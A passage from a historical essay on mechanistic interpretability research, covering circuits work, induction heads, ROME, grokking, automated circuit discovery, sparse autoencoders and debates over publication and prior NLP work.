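*Zoom In* ends by acknowledging "some anxiety" among interpretability researchers that others found their work too qualitative and unscientific. Machine learning researchers tended to want a benchmark that could rank interpretability methods, while people who studied human-computer interaction wanted tests with users. The Circuits articles offered neither. Olah and colleagues proposed to judge the work as natural science, by whether its claims about a particular network were true. For example, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict how changing its weights will affect the network. They compared themselves to Robert Hooke, whose drawings of cells were also qualitative. This is a fair defence of observing before measuring, but a conference referee in 2020 would have had no agreed way to judge a paper by that standard.

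### Why Olah called it "mechanistic"

The simplest kind of saliency map, the usual interpretability tool in computer vision at the time, measures how much the network's score for a category would change if each pixel changed slightly:

saliency of pixel i = | ∂(score for "dog") / ∂(pixel i) |

If the pixels with the highest values outline the dog, people tend to conclude that the network is looking at the dog.

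Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that this conclusion could be badly wrong. They took a trained network and replaced its weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting nearest the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network's decisions should change completely. Maps from one popular method, Guided Backpropagation, hardly changed. They still outlined the objects in the picture, much as a simple edge-finding program would, although the network could no longer recognise anything. In a second test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels and again found that some methods gave similar maps. The simple gradient above and a method called Grad-CAM passed both tests, so the results didn't discredit saliency maps in general, but they showed that people couldn't tell a good map from a bad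 one by eye, which was how most people had been judging them.

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Olah has confirmed more than once that he chose the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuit analysis from methods such as saliency maps, which show which pixels matter but not what the network does with them. The author notes in *Zoom In* say that Olah began trying to understand "the mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights" in 2018. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compared this task to working out how a program works from its compiled code, with the weights as the instructions.

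Olah's group still used related techniques. To show which part of a photograph excited a curve detector, Cammarata and colleagues calculated how much each neuron in the previous layer had contributed. They went back only one layer, where the contributions add up and researchers agree on how to calculate them. The new name reflected a different aim, but the group had not broken with older methods as completely as the name suggests. The name also made most sense in computer vision, since language researchers had never relied so heavily on saliency maps.

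### Why Distill stopped

Distill announced a hiatus in July 2021, three months after the last Circuits article, and it never reopened. The editors had founded it expecting a journal's approval to help unusual work count as real research, but in their closing statement, Distill (2021), they said they no longer believed this. After several years, they thought that open-minded institutions would take a good article seriously wherever it appeared, and that conservative ones would ignore it even in a journal. They also thought that few people had the time or the combination of scientific and design skills to write such articles, and that this held authors back more than the lack of a venue.

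The journal was also exhausting its volunteers. Editors had sometimes spent more than 50 hours improving one submission, and might then have to reject it. They had tried to cut back on this work in 2018. Critics also complained that Distill published too many articles by its own editors, so the editors turned down some of their own articles that they thought worth reading. They did not think they had behaved improperly, but running the journal made their own writing in it look suspect.

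They concluded that most authors would do better to publish their own work. They listed possible benefits of journal review, such as catching errors, giving feedback to junior researchers and making rival groups answer each other's criticism, but doubted that it did these things well. They thought authors often got quicker and more useful comments by asking colleagues. Olah, the founder, had wanted a journal to make his work legitimate. He was one of the four people who drafted this statement, so he had by then decided that a journal couldn't do that.

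### Anthropic and the Transformer Circuits site

In 2021 Olah left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, which gave safety as its purpose. Others from the Circuits group joined him there, and the work moved from images to language. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later described Olah as one of the first people to attempt a systematic programme to understand all the parts of a network. Amodei is not a neutral source, and he admits that what he saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic colours his view. Anthropic's support mattered because it let Olah's team spend years on the subject without needing approval from a journal or grant committee.

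The team published on its own website, the Transformer Circuits thread, which looked much like Distill and had similar interactive diagrams. It had no independent editors. The first major paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (December 2021), by Nelson Elhage, Neel Nanda and colleagues, studied tiny language models that contained only attention heads. In a model with one layer of heads, the score for each possible next token is a sum:

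score(next) = direct(current, next) + Σ attention(current, earlier) × effect(earlier, next)

The first term is what the model predicts from the current token alone. The sum covers every head and every token so far. "Attention" is how strongly a head attends from the current token to an earlier one, and "effect" is how much attending to that token raises the score of a possible next token. Researchers can calculate the effects for every pair of tokens from the model's weights, without running the model on any text.

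The equation also predicts mistakes. Suppose a head has learned the phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Then both "in" and "at" must attend to "keep", and "keep" must raise the scores of both "mind" and "bay". Since the effect of "keep" doesn't depend on which word attends to it, the head also makes "keep … in bay" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found this error in a real model. In a model with two layers, heads in the second layer can use the results of heads in the first, and Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads by studying this.

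### The evidence in the induction heads paper

In March 2022 the team published *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, on how much those heads matter in models that people use. Language models usually predict the later parts of a text better than the beginning, because they have more context. Olsson and colleagues called this in-context learning and measured it by comparing a model's average error at the 500th and 50th tokens. They suspected that induction heads might account for most of it, even in large models.

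Olsson and colleagues gave six arguments, starting with one about timing. They followed 34 models through training and found that induction heads appeared during a short period early on in every model with more than one layer. In-context learning improved sharply in the same period and then stayed roughly constant. One-layer models, which can't ordinarily form induction heads, showed no sharp improvement. The match is striking but correlational. Olsson and colleagues pointed out that a model may learn to combine layers in general around then, which would let other useful mechanisms form at the same time.

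For the second argument, they changed the models' design. They built the information that an earlier head normally supplies into the attention calculation, so that even one-layer models could form induction heads. One-layer models then showed the jump in in-context learning, and two-layer models showed it earlier than before. This was a real intervention, but it changed the whole design and may have helped the models in other ways too.

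The most direct test was to switch off heads in trained models, one at a time, and measure how much in-context learning disappeared. In small models made only of attention heads, the test gave good causal evidence that nearly all in-context learning came from induction heads. The results were similar but less clear in small models that also had ordinary neuron layers, and the researchers didn't run the test on their large models.

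The other three arguments were about whether the results from small models carry over to large ones. The fourth was that some heads in a large model copied repeated text and also did more abstract things. Olsson and colleagues found one that attended to the matching word when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. They selected their examples, which therefore show that a head can do both but not how often heads do. The fifth argument was that the same mechanism could plausibly produce the abstract behavior, since a head that finds identical earlier tokens might also find similar ones. The sixth was that large models looked like small ones on every measure the researchers could take, so the same explanation probably held.

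"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" described its evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but mostly correlational for large ones. Later work suggests this caution was justified, since Llama-2-7b could still translate lists of words after Feucht and colleagues disabled its main token-copying heads.

Even so, Saphra and Wiegreffe, who are often critical of the MI community, say the paper's result excited NLP researchers. Those researchers had already sorted individual attention heads by what they appeared to do, and Saphra and Wiegreffe credit Olsson and colleagues with going further by explaining how pairs of heads work together.

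### Forums, chat groups and training programmes

Anthropic's papers were the most polished part of a much larger, more informal literature. Until mid-2023, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, most MI research appeared on blogs or on two connected forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where people had been discussing the dangers of advanced AI for years. Some discussion also took place on Slack, where more than 600 people had joined Distill's Circuits channel by January 2021, twice as many as when *Curve Detectors* came out the year before. The group offered small projects to newcomers who asked. A separate Slack for open-source MI work, a Discord reading group and a few invitation-only workshops came later.

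In August 2020 a pseudonymous writer called nostalgebraist described the "logit lens", which became a widely used method, in a post on the forum LessWrong. A language model's final step turns its last layer's activations into scores for the next token. The logit lens applies that step to earlier layers to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. In the middle layers of GPT-2, the result was often already a sensible guess. Anyone with the model could try this in an afternoon, and many people did. Researchers later used the method in academic papers too, and some criticised it for giving a very incomplete account of what causes the model's output. Language researchers had already made the same complaint about probes.

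Many people in these groups came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. Often they had come across the argument that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, and thought that understanding the models might help prevent one. From 2021 the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, became one of the main ways into the field. Its participants could start MI research without first finding a doctoral supervisor who approved of the subject. Some people in the community thought that publishing such work at all was risky because it might help others build more powerful models.

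### What the researchers gained and lost

The most obvious benefit of publishing outside conferences was freedom to choose a paper's length and form. The Circuits group knew that ten neurons in a six-year-old vision network would have been an odd subject for a conference paper, and a page limit would have ruled out most of the diagrams. The induction heads paper was also far longer than a conference would have allowed. Researchers with partial results could publish them in short forum posts, which others could correct or build on within days. This speed came mainly from avoiding journals as well, because Distill, which also had no page limit, warned authors that an article often took more than 100 hours of work.

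Researchers who published without formal review still received criticism. Before *Zoom In* appeared, Olah had presented its ideas at a visualisation workshop, two AI institutes and a neuroscience centre. The neuroscientist Brian Wandell had persuaded the group to rely less on one kind of measurement and pay more attention to families of neurons, which they thought made their work much stronger. Anthropic's team later invited outside researchers to comment on some of its papers and printed the comments underneath. But in each case the authors chose their critics. A referee might have insisted on a test that the authors had decided to skip, such as switching off heads in a large model.

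Authors who pick their own reviewers are also unlikely to pick people they have never heard of. The Circuits group knew vision researchers and neuroscientists, who were the right people to ask about curve detectors. When the work moved to language in 2021, the most relevant critics were at BlackboxNLP and in the ACL interpretability track. Submitting the papers there would have put them in front of these critics automatically. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that many language researchers didn't know the new community existed, and that its members may have mistaken those researchers' absence from the forums for a lack of interest. Missing these critics was probably the most serious loss, because MI researchers went on to develop some methods that were already in the literature.

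Distill articles at least had peer review and appeared in Google Scholar, the search engine that many academics use to count citations, but forum posts had no such standing. How much the lack of academic credit mattered depended on the writer. Olah and his colleagues at Anthropic had salaries, computers and a large audience, so they could do without a conference's approval, but someone finishing a training programme and hoping for a doctoral place or an academic job usually needed it.

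## The first main-track papers, 2022 to early 2024

From late 2022, MI researchers began to earn the academic credit that they couldn't get from forum posts. Neel Nanda later called his ICLR 2023 paper on "grokking" the joint first MI paper at a top machine learning conference. He was commenting on the forum post that led to the paper, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022). His claim is true only if "MI" is used in its narrow cultural sense, because NeurIPS had already published the gender-bias study and ROME.

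Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2023 Venue Overview* lists 4,955 submissions and 1,575 acceptances, or 32 per cent. ICLR labelled 280 of the accepted papers "top 25%" and another 91 "top 5%". These are rough percentages of accepted papers, not of all submissions.

### Where a model stores a fact

Meng, Bau and two colleagues, all at universities, introduced ROME in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, a poster at NeurIPS 2022. They wanted to know where a GPT model stores a fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. NeurIPS listed the paper under "NLP" and "interpretability", with no mention of mechanisms or safety.

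They gave the model the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added random noise to its representation of the landmark's name, which made "Seattle" unlikely. Then, in a form of activation patching, they restored one activation at a time from a clean run to see which ones made "Seattle" likely again. Over about a thousand facts, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Feed-forward modules, the layers of ordinary neurons that alternate with attention, were the decisive components.

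To change a fact, they changed one weight matrix in one of these modules. Without a correction for overlap with other facts, the edit is:

new W = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Here k is the pattern of neuron activations at the end of the subject's name, and W turns it into the module's output. The researchers look for an output v that would make the model answer "Paris" instead. The new matrix turns k into exactly v and leaves the output unchanged for any pattern that has nothing in common with k.

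The edits worked well, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored in those modules. But in 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that the tracing results barely predicted which layer was best to edit. If an edit can succeed in a layer where tracing showed little sign of the fact, a successful edit is weak evidence that the model stored the fact there.

### A model of the Othello board

Another academic paper, *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), from a Harvard group and its collaborators, received a higher distinction at ICLR, an oral presentation in the top 5 per cent. It addressed a question that people well outside MI were arguing about, whether language models only memorise surface statistics or represent the things that the text describes.

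Li and colleagues trained a small GPT model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, using only lists of moves, without the board or the rules. After 20 million computer-generated games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time. They then trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got about a fifth of the squares wrong, but probes with a hidden layer got as few as 1.7 per cent wrong.

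The NLP researchers had learned that a probe with a hidden layer might compute the answer itself, so Li and colleagues also adjusted the model's activations until the probe classified a disc as the opposite colour. The model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced it. This is much better evidence that the model uses the information than the probe's accuracy alone.

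The referees accepted the paper's claim that the representation was nonlinear, but that finding depended on how the researchers had labelled the squares. In a weekend project, Nanda found that a linear probe works well if the squares are labelled "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". The model predicts moves for both players in turn, so it can use the same calculation for each if it tracks which discs belong to the player about to move. He published the result with Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg, one of the original authors, as *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). It appeared at BlackboxNLP, a workshop run by language researchers.

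### Twenty-six attention heads and a critical referee

The other paper in Nanda's "joint first" was *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Its last author was Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley. Wang, Variengien and colleagues tried to explain how GPT-2 small, a real language model with 144 attention heads, finishes a sentence that begins "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The sensible next word is "Mary", the indirect object. One way to get it is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other.

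The researchers worked backwards from the output. They replaced one head's contribution with its value from a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along a chosen route through the network, so that they could separate its direct effects from its effects through other heads. This led them to three main steps:

1. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat. Induction heads send the same signal by another route.
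2. At the end of the sentence, other heads pick up this signal and steer attention away from "John".
3. "Name mover" heads therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name into the prediction.

Two heads made the right answer less likely, perhaps to stop the model from being too confident. When the researchers disabled all the name movers, performance fell by only 5 per cent because "backup" heads took over. A small change after disabling a part therefore doesn't prove that the model wasn't using it.

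Wang and colleagues measured performance as the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". The full model averaged 3.56. When they replaced everything outside the 26-head circuit with average activations, the difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87 per cent of the full model's performance. They called this measure faithfulness and pointed out that it isn't enough, because a model might have two identical circuits that can each do the task. A researcher who found only one would get a perfect faithfulness score but wrongly predict that disabling it would stop the behaviour.

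They therefore also tested completeness, by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checking that the two still performed alike. The circuit passed when they removed heads at random or one type at a time. But when they searched for damaging combinations, they found a gap of 3.09 between the circuit and the model, almost as large as the whole effect. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful but failed even the easier completeness tests. The two circuits did about equally badly on the hardest test.

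The circuit also suggested that, if the model works by detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Adding "Mary had a good day" before the last sentence raised the rate at which GPT-2 small preferred "John" from 0.7 to 23 per cent, while repeating "John" once more had no similar effect. The researchers admitted that someone could have found this trick without knowing the circuit.

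On OpenReview, one referee noticed that the draft described the task as completing the sentence with "Mary", while the experiments measured only whether the model gave "Mary" a higher probability than "John". GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the other 99.3 per cent of the time, but gave it an average probability of only 49 per cent. The referee also questioned the use of averages, since a circuit that scores too high on some sentences and too low on others can look accurate overall. ICLR accepted the paper as a poster but asked the authors to discuss its limits more critically and to justify their claims or tone them down. The referees objected to how much the paper claimed, but they don't seem to have thought that circuits were an unsuitable subject for the conference.

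Someone who helped answer the reviews later wrote that the critical reviewer had been right on several points and that the experience had improved their opinion of academic peer review. Redwood's own later tests also suggested that the circuit was missing something important.

The circuit has since become a standard test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used it to study why GPT-2 small gets some of these sentences wrong, and put the model's accuracy at about 80 per cent. The circuit may now be too well known to test whether an AI system can discover circuits, because the system may simply be remembering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes a description of the circuit by GPT-5 that gets the main types of attention head right but wrongly credits the work to Anthropic.

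### Modular addition, step by step

Some networks first memorise their training examples and fail on everything else, then suddenly begin to get new examples right long after they have stopped making mistakes on the training ones. This is called grokking. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains what happened inside one small network that did this.

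The network learned to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. After about 10,000 passes through this data, it suddenly learned to answer nearly all the others too.

The network represents each number as a position on a circle and adds numbers by adding angles, much as adding hours moves the hand of a clock. It uses five circles, each with its own step size. On the first circle, each increase of 1 moves the position by 14/113 of a full turn. For 50 + 80, the total is 130, so the correct answer is 17 modulo 113. The number 50 lands at 700/113 of a turn, which is the same position as 22/113 after removing six whole turns, and 80 lands at 103/113. Adding these gives 125/113, or 12/113 after removing another whole turn, which is also where 17 lands.

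The network can't add angles directly, because it represents each position by its sine and cosine. Its attention heads and neurons combine them with a rule from school trigonometry, where w is the angle of one step:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

A similar rule gives the sine. The output weights then compare the result with every possible answer c and add up the comparisons across the five circles:

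score(c) = Σ cos(w(a + b − c))

The cosine is 1 when c is in the right place and lower otherwise. More than one circle is needed because a wrong answer can land very close to the right one. On the first circle, for example, 25 scores 0.998, almost the same as 17. The table gives positions in 113ths of a turn.

| Step size | 50 | 80 | 50 + 80 | Score for 17 | Score for 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
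| 14 | 22 | 103 | 12 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 55 | 88 | 30 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 16 | 3 | 19 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 66 | 83 | 36 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | 92 | 93 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | | | | 5 | 1.395 |

Only the right answer can score 1 on every circle. The real network weights some circles more than others, but the principle is the same.

Nanda and colleagues had good evidence for this. They found the five step sizes in the network's weights, and scores of this form explained 95 per cent of the variation in its outputs. Of its 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula that used just one of the circles. Removing any of the five step sizes from the output made the network much worse, while removing everything else cut its loss (the measure of error that training minimises) by 70 per cent.

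Because they knew the algorithm, they could measure how much of it the network had learned at each point in training. One measure was how well the network performed using only the five circles' contribution to the output. The other was how much its performance on the training examples fell when the five circles were removed. Removing them should greatly reduce performance if the network is using the algorithm, but barely affect it if the network has memorised its answers.

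The two measures showed three phases. For the first 1,400 passes the network memorised. Between 1,400 and 9,400 it gradually built the algorithm. Weight decay, a training rule that penalises large weights, then led it to discard what it had memorised. It started to get new pairs right only in this last phase, so the sudden improvement came from a gradual change that ordinary test scores had not shown.

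The researchers could not use this to predict when a network would grok, because they knew which circles to measure only after studying the finished network.

Later work explained more about grokking. Barez and colleagues describe one account in which a memorising circuit competes with a more efficient general one. This account correctly predicted that a network could also "ungrok", or grok only partly. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) notes that researchers have also found grokking in other kinds of network, so the Transformer design isn't the cause. Others reported that some networks seemed to learn modular addition with a different algorithm, which cast doubt on how general Nanda's explanation was. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* argues that all the networks reach the same solution.

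### What Nanda thought review had added

Nanda had worked with Olah at Anthropic, and Filan (2023) introduced him in a podcast interview as an independent researcher about to join DeepMind. Two of his co-authors were also independent. The other two, Lawrence Chan and Steinhardt, were at UC Berkeley and knew how to write for a conference. Steinhardt suggested presenting the work as a search for progress measures, which connected it to a question many machine learning researchers already had about why abilities appear suddenly. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* went to ICLR under "Social Aspects of Machine Learning", a category that covered AI safety, interpretability, fairness and privacy. ICLR put it in the top 25 per cent.

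In a comment on the forum post, Nanda wrote that the paper had received more than 100 citations in under a year, although he thought a fair number only cited it to show that MI existed. He said peer review had made the writing, ideas and experiments "much better and clearer" and the work look more respectable, but it had also pushed some of the more interesting speculation into an appendix. He found the process so tedious that he was grateful to Chan for doing almost all of it. He guessed that less than half of the paper's benefit to the field came from formal publication, and said a popular Twitter thread had done more to make people aware of it.

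He also thought people overrated the result. The methods were specific to modular addition, and he expected even a one-layer language model to be far harder to explain. His choice of problem also helped with the referees, because grokking was a puzzle that people cared about for its own sake, and it happened in a network small enough to reverse-engineer completely.

### Automating the search

Finding the 26 heads had taken a lot of patience. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) tried to automate part of the work in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Arthur Conmy had co-written the Redwood paper, and FAR AI, an AI safety research institute, lists the new paper among its publications. NeurIPS accepted it in 2023 as a spotlight, which ranks above an ordinary poster.

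A person still chooses the behaviour, a set of prompts and a way to score the model. The algorithm, ACDC, then starts with every connection in the network and works back from the output. It replaces the signal along one connection with the signal from a corrupted prompt. It deletes the connection if the output hardly changes, then moves on to the next. The remaining connections form the proposed circuit.

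The main test was a task that other researchers had already studied by hand, in which GPT-2 small completes a phrase such as "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. Conmy and colleagues report that earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and that these connections covered all five types of component in the known circuit. This doesn't show that ACDC found every connection the earlier researchers did. The comparison is also limited by the handmade circuit, which may be incomplete in the same way as the one for Mary and John.

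Referees rarely rerun code, and review missed a bug in the paper by Conmy and colleagues. After the paper was accepted, they added a note to the preprint saying that they had fixed the bug, which was behind the very low score of "16H", one of the methods they had compared with ACDC. ACDC was also slow, since it tests connections one by one. Attribution patching, which appeared the same year as ACDC, is faster because it estimates the effects instead. Atkinson and Prakash (2024) teach both methods in *Automatic Circuit Discovery*. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, also a NeurIPS paper, offered another alternative in 2024.

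### Two papers on sparse autoencoders

In autumn 2023, two groups showed within weeks of each other that sparse autoencoders could find interpretable features in language models. Only one group's work went through peer review.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was written by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues from small organisations, including the open-source group EleutherAI, the MATS training programme and Apollo Research, an AI safety company. They studied Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million weights. To judge a feature without relying on their own impressions, they had a larger language model describe it from examples and then predict, from the description alone, where it would be active. Their features scored higher on this test than individual neurons or the directions found by older statistical methods. They also used the Mary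 and John task to test whether changing a few features would change the model's answer.

Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* on the Transformer Circuits site. They studied a much smaller model, with a single layer of 512 neurons, but in far greater depth. They extracted thousands of features from those neurons, including one for Arabic script and one for DNA sequences, and readers could browse them in an interactive display.

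Cunningham and colleagues also presented their work at a NeurIPS workshop in December 2023, before ICLR accepted it for 2024. The clearest benefit of ICLR's review was a formal publication, which people coming out of a training programme needed more than Anthropic's staff did.

It is harder to argue that peer review made the main finding more believable, because the two groups had reached similar conclusions on different models, and within weeks Nanda had posted a replication of Anthropic's work on the Alignment Forum. A successful replication is better evidence than a referee's approval. But few people volunteer to replicate work by authors they have never heard of, while referees have to look at a paper whoever wrote it.

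Academics cited Anthropic's paper even though it had not been reviewed. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite it and the ICLR paper together as the sources for the method, and they criticize both on the same grounds. The method assumes that a model combines features by simple addition and that few are active at once, and showing that the model uses them takes resource-intensive experiments. Citation counts are a poor way to decide which paper had more influence. Databases handle web articles like Anthropic's unevenly, and they can split the other paper's citations between versions because the ICLR version lists Huben first and Cunningham second.

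### Should they have published at all?

Some people in AI safety thought MI too risky to publish because they feared it would help others build more powerful models before anyone knew how to make them safe. They had some reason to worry by late 2022, when the designers of H3, an alternative to the attention-based Transformer, tested their models on a task based on induction heads to find out what the models lacked, then changed the design accordingly. Anthropic's safety research had helped, at least a little, with someone else's capabilities research. It is hard to say how much difference this made, since the designers might have found the weakness another way.

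Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan set out the arguments in a 2023 forum post, *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* They thought researchers should publish widely when a result was unlikely to improve capabilities, and otherwise show it first to a few people they trusted. This is sensible, but it requires researchers to predict how others will use a finding, and to be honest with themselves about it when publishing would help their careers. Anthropic's team could hardly have known that a paper about copying repeated text would interest the designers of a rival to the Transformer.

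The argument for publishing was that MI needed criticism and more people. The first papers support both points. An ICLR referee found problems in the Redwood paper that its authors and their colleagues had not fixed. Nanda reported that at least one of his MATS mentees had entered the field because of the grokking paper. He acknowledged the worry about capabilities, but guessed that good interpretability work was "strongly net good". He was less sure that MI deserved a larger share of AI safety effort.

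Much of the disagreement was about making results public, so the argument for secrecy applied mainly to results that nobody had posted yet. The grokking work had been on the Alignment Forum since August 2022, and anyone who wanted to use it to build better models could have read it months before ICLR accepted it. Submitting work that was already online to a conference added scrutiny and academic credit at fairly little extra risk, although it did bring the work to more capabilities researchers.

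The worry persisted as the field grew. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a 2024 review submitted to a peer-reviewed machine learning journal, Bereska and Gavves of the University of Amsterdam still counted capability gains among the field's risks.

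## The dispute with NLP researchers and what the newer field owed them

When MI researchers began submitting to conferences, people who had analysed language models for years recognised parts of their papers. In 2023 and 2024 several complained, mostly on Twitter, that MI authors ignored earlier research or presented old methods as new. If they were right, MI won acceptance partly with borrowed methods. But researchers can borrow a method and still persuade referees on their own, so what MI owed NLP researchers also depends on who the MI researchers were, who reviewed their papers and where they published.

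### The complaints

Saphra and Wiegreffe collected the complaints in *Mechanistic?*. One came from Yonatan Belinkov in 2023, about a paper that Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues had just published on representation engineering, a steering method. He called the paper important and said he was excited to see it, but thought it ignored a large body of research from the previous five years, including direct precedents and better baselines.

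Others were less polite. Jacob Andreas wrote that it was again the time of year "when we reinvent probing". Shauli Ravfogel said that earlier papers had already made many of the claims in one post, apart from those about its autoencoder, and he suspected that many of the findings didn't need the autoencoder. He added that neglecting earlier work in this way was "not atypical". Yoav Artzi thought another supposedly new ability of language models probably dated back to the word vectors of 2014, though the newer models were likely much better at it.

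These few tweets were chosen by two people who agreed with them, so they can't show how common the neglect was. The field's teaching materials are better evidence. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that popular MI guides often started their coverage of language model research in 2021 or 2022. A newcomer who relied on these guides would have missed the arguments about probes and attention, and the first papers on activation patching.

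Belinkov's example is also awkward evidence against MI, because the organisers of the first ICML workshop on the subject did not consider representation engineering mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe include it because they classify papers by their authors' backgrounds and contacts. Andreas said in 2024 that he still couldn't see much difference between mechanistic and other interpretability, except in the authors' social networks. If MI is defined by who writes the papers, its community gets blamed for work that some of its members would have put in another field.

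### A critic from within AI safety

Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher at MIT, made a related criticism from inside AI safety. In May 2023 he told Filan that interpretability researchers in that community were sometimes too eager to start new lines of work, rename existing ideas and repeat what others had done. His main example came from general machine learning rather than NLP. He said that superposition and polysemanticity were very similar to "entanglement", which other researchers had long studied and had found many ways to reduce.

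Anthropic had published one such method in 2022, the softmax linear unit. It makes the neurons in a layer compete:

output of neuron i = xᵢ × exp(xᵢ) / Σ exp(xⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the neuron's input, and the sum covers all the neurons in the layer. In a layer of two neurons with inputs of 4 and 0, the first neuron outputs 3.93. If both inputs are 4, each neuron outputs only 2. A network that spreads one feature over several neurons loses much of the signal, so training favors giving each feature its own neuron. Casper called the paper "very cool" but said disentanglement researchers had already used this kind of competition between neurons, known as lateral inhibition, along with quite a few other approaches.

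Filan objected that Anthropic's paper used the term "lateral inhibition", and that one of the original papers on polysemanticity discussed disentanglement. Casper agreed that the citations existed and that the authors probably knew the older work. He worried more about their readers, who heard a lot about Anthropic's method and much less about the alternatives. He admitted to the same habit, since nobody can read all of machine learning. He also accepted that separate vocabularies can be useful. Turing machines and the lambda calculus, for example, turned out to be equivalent definitions of computation, and computer scientists arguably learned more by studying both.

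This is a milder charge than reinvention, and I̶t̶ is easier to believe.

Casper had also listed 21 or 22 papers whose interpretability tools he thought engineers should want to use. Most came from outside the AI safety community, although he called the list subjective and incomplete.

### The panel in Singapore

Belinkov tried to bring the two groups together. In a 2023 post that began "We are interested!", he invited MI researchers to submit to ACL venues. He pointed out that BlackboxNLP had been the largest NLP workshop for several years and that all the main NLP conferences had an interpretability track. He argued that meeting at the same conferences would help the field grow, even if people disagreed with each other's approaches.

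He was also one of the organisers of BlackboxNLP 2023, held in Singapore on 7 December. The programme listed mechanistic interpretability among the workshop's topics, and one of the two invited talks was Antoine Bosselut's "From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Reasoning". Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg's paper on the Othello model was one of eight oral presentations. The organisers had invited MI researchers to the hour-long closing panel, which discussed the divide between the communities.

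According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Nanda conceded that MI researchers had begun to engage with general machine learning conferences but not with the NLP tracks and workshops that had similar aims and methods. His own paper that morning was an exception.

### What the methods owed to earlier work

Mechanistic interpretability's debt to NLP research is clearest for activation patching. Vig's and Geiger's groups both published the method in 2020, about two years before ROME and Redwood's study of the Mary and John sentences. MI researchers added patching along a chosen route and an automated search. They also used patching for a somewhat different purpose. Geiger's group started with an algorithm to test, whereas Redwood's built an explanation from patching results.

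MI researchers later acknowledged the earlier work. The organisers of the 2024 ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop cited Vig and Geiger ahead of ROME in the list of patching methods in their call for papers. Geiger, who came from the older field, was one of those organisers. He and others have also argued for the strictest definition of "mechanistic", which requires a complete causal path from input to output.

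MI researchers changed probes much less. NLP researchers were training them by 2016, and by 2018 Giulianelli and colleagues had used one to alter a model's activations. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed a property from the activations and checked whether the model's behaviour changed. The Othello study addressed a new question, but NLP researchers had already combined probes with interventions.

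Some MI researchers first treated probing as a separate subject. In their 2024 review, Bereska and Gavves classed it as "concept-based" interpretability, which starts with a concept and looks for it inside the model, whereas MI starts with the model's parts. But Nanda said in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple, boring and effective. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka write in their 2025 review, *Unboxing the Black Box*, that people now often class probing as mechanistic. Andreas's joke was fair in this case, because the label for probing changed more than the method did.

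The kind of steering that Belinkov complained about also has a long history in NLP. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues showed that arithmetic on word vectors could solve analogies:

vector("king") − vector("man") + vector("woman") ≈ vector("queen")

Steering applies the same idea to a running model:

new activation = old activation + α × d

Here d is a direction that represents some quality, such as honesty, and α sets how strongly it is applied. One way to find d is to subtract the activations for one prompt from those for a prompt with the opposite quality. Nishant Subramani, Nivedita Suresh and Matthew Peters published work on steering vectors for language models in an ACL collection in 2022, a year before Zou and colleagues' paper. The newer researchers' main addition was to apply the method to safety, with directions for qualities such as honesty and harmlessness.

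Sparse autoencoders have several ancestors. Sparse coding, which describes a signal as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary, is older than either community, and Casper said that MI researchers had themselves pointed out the similarity. In 2016 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues applied it to words with more than one meaning. The vector for "tie", for example, is roughly a weighted sum:

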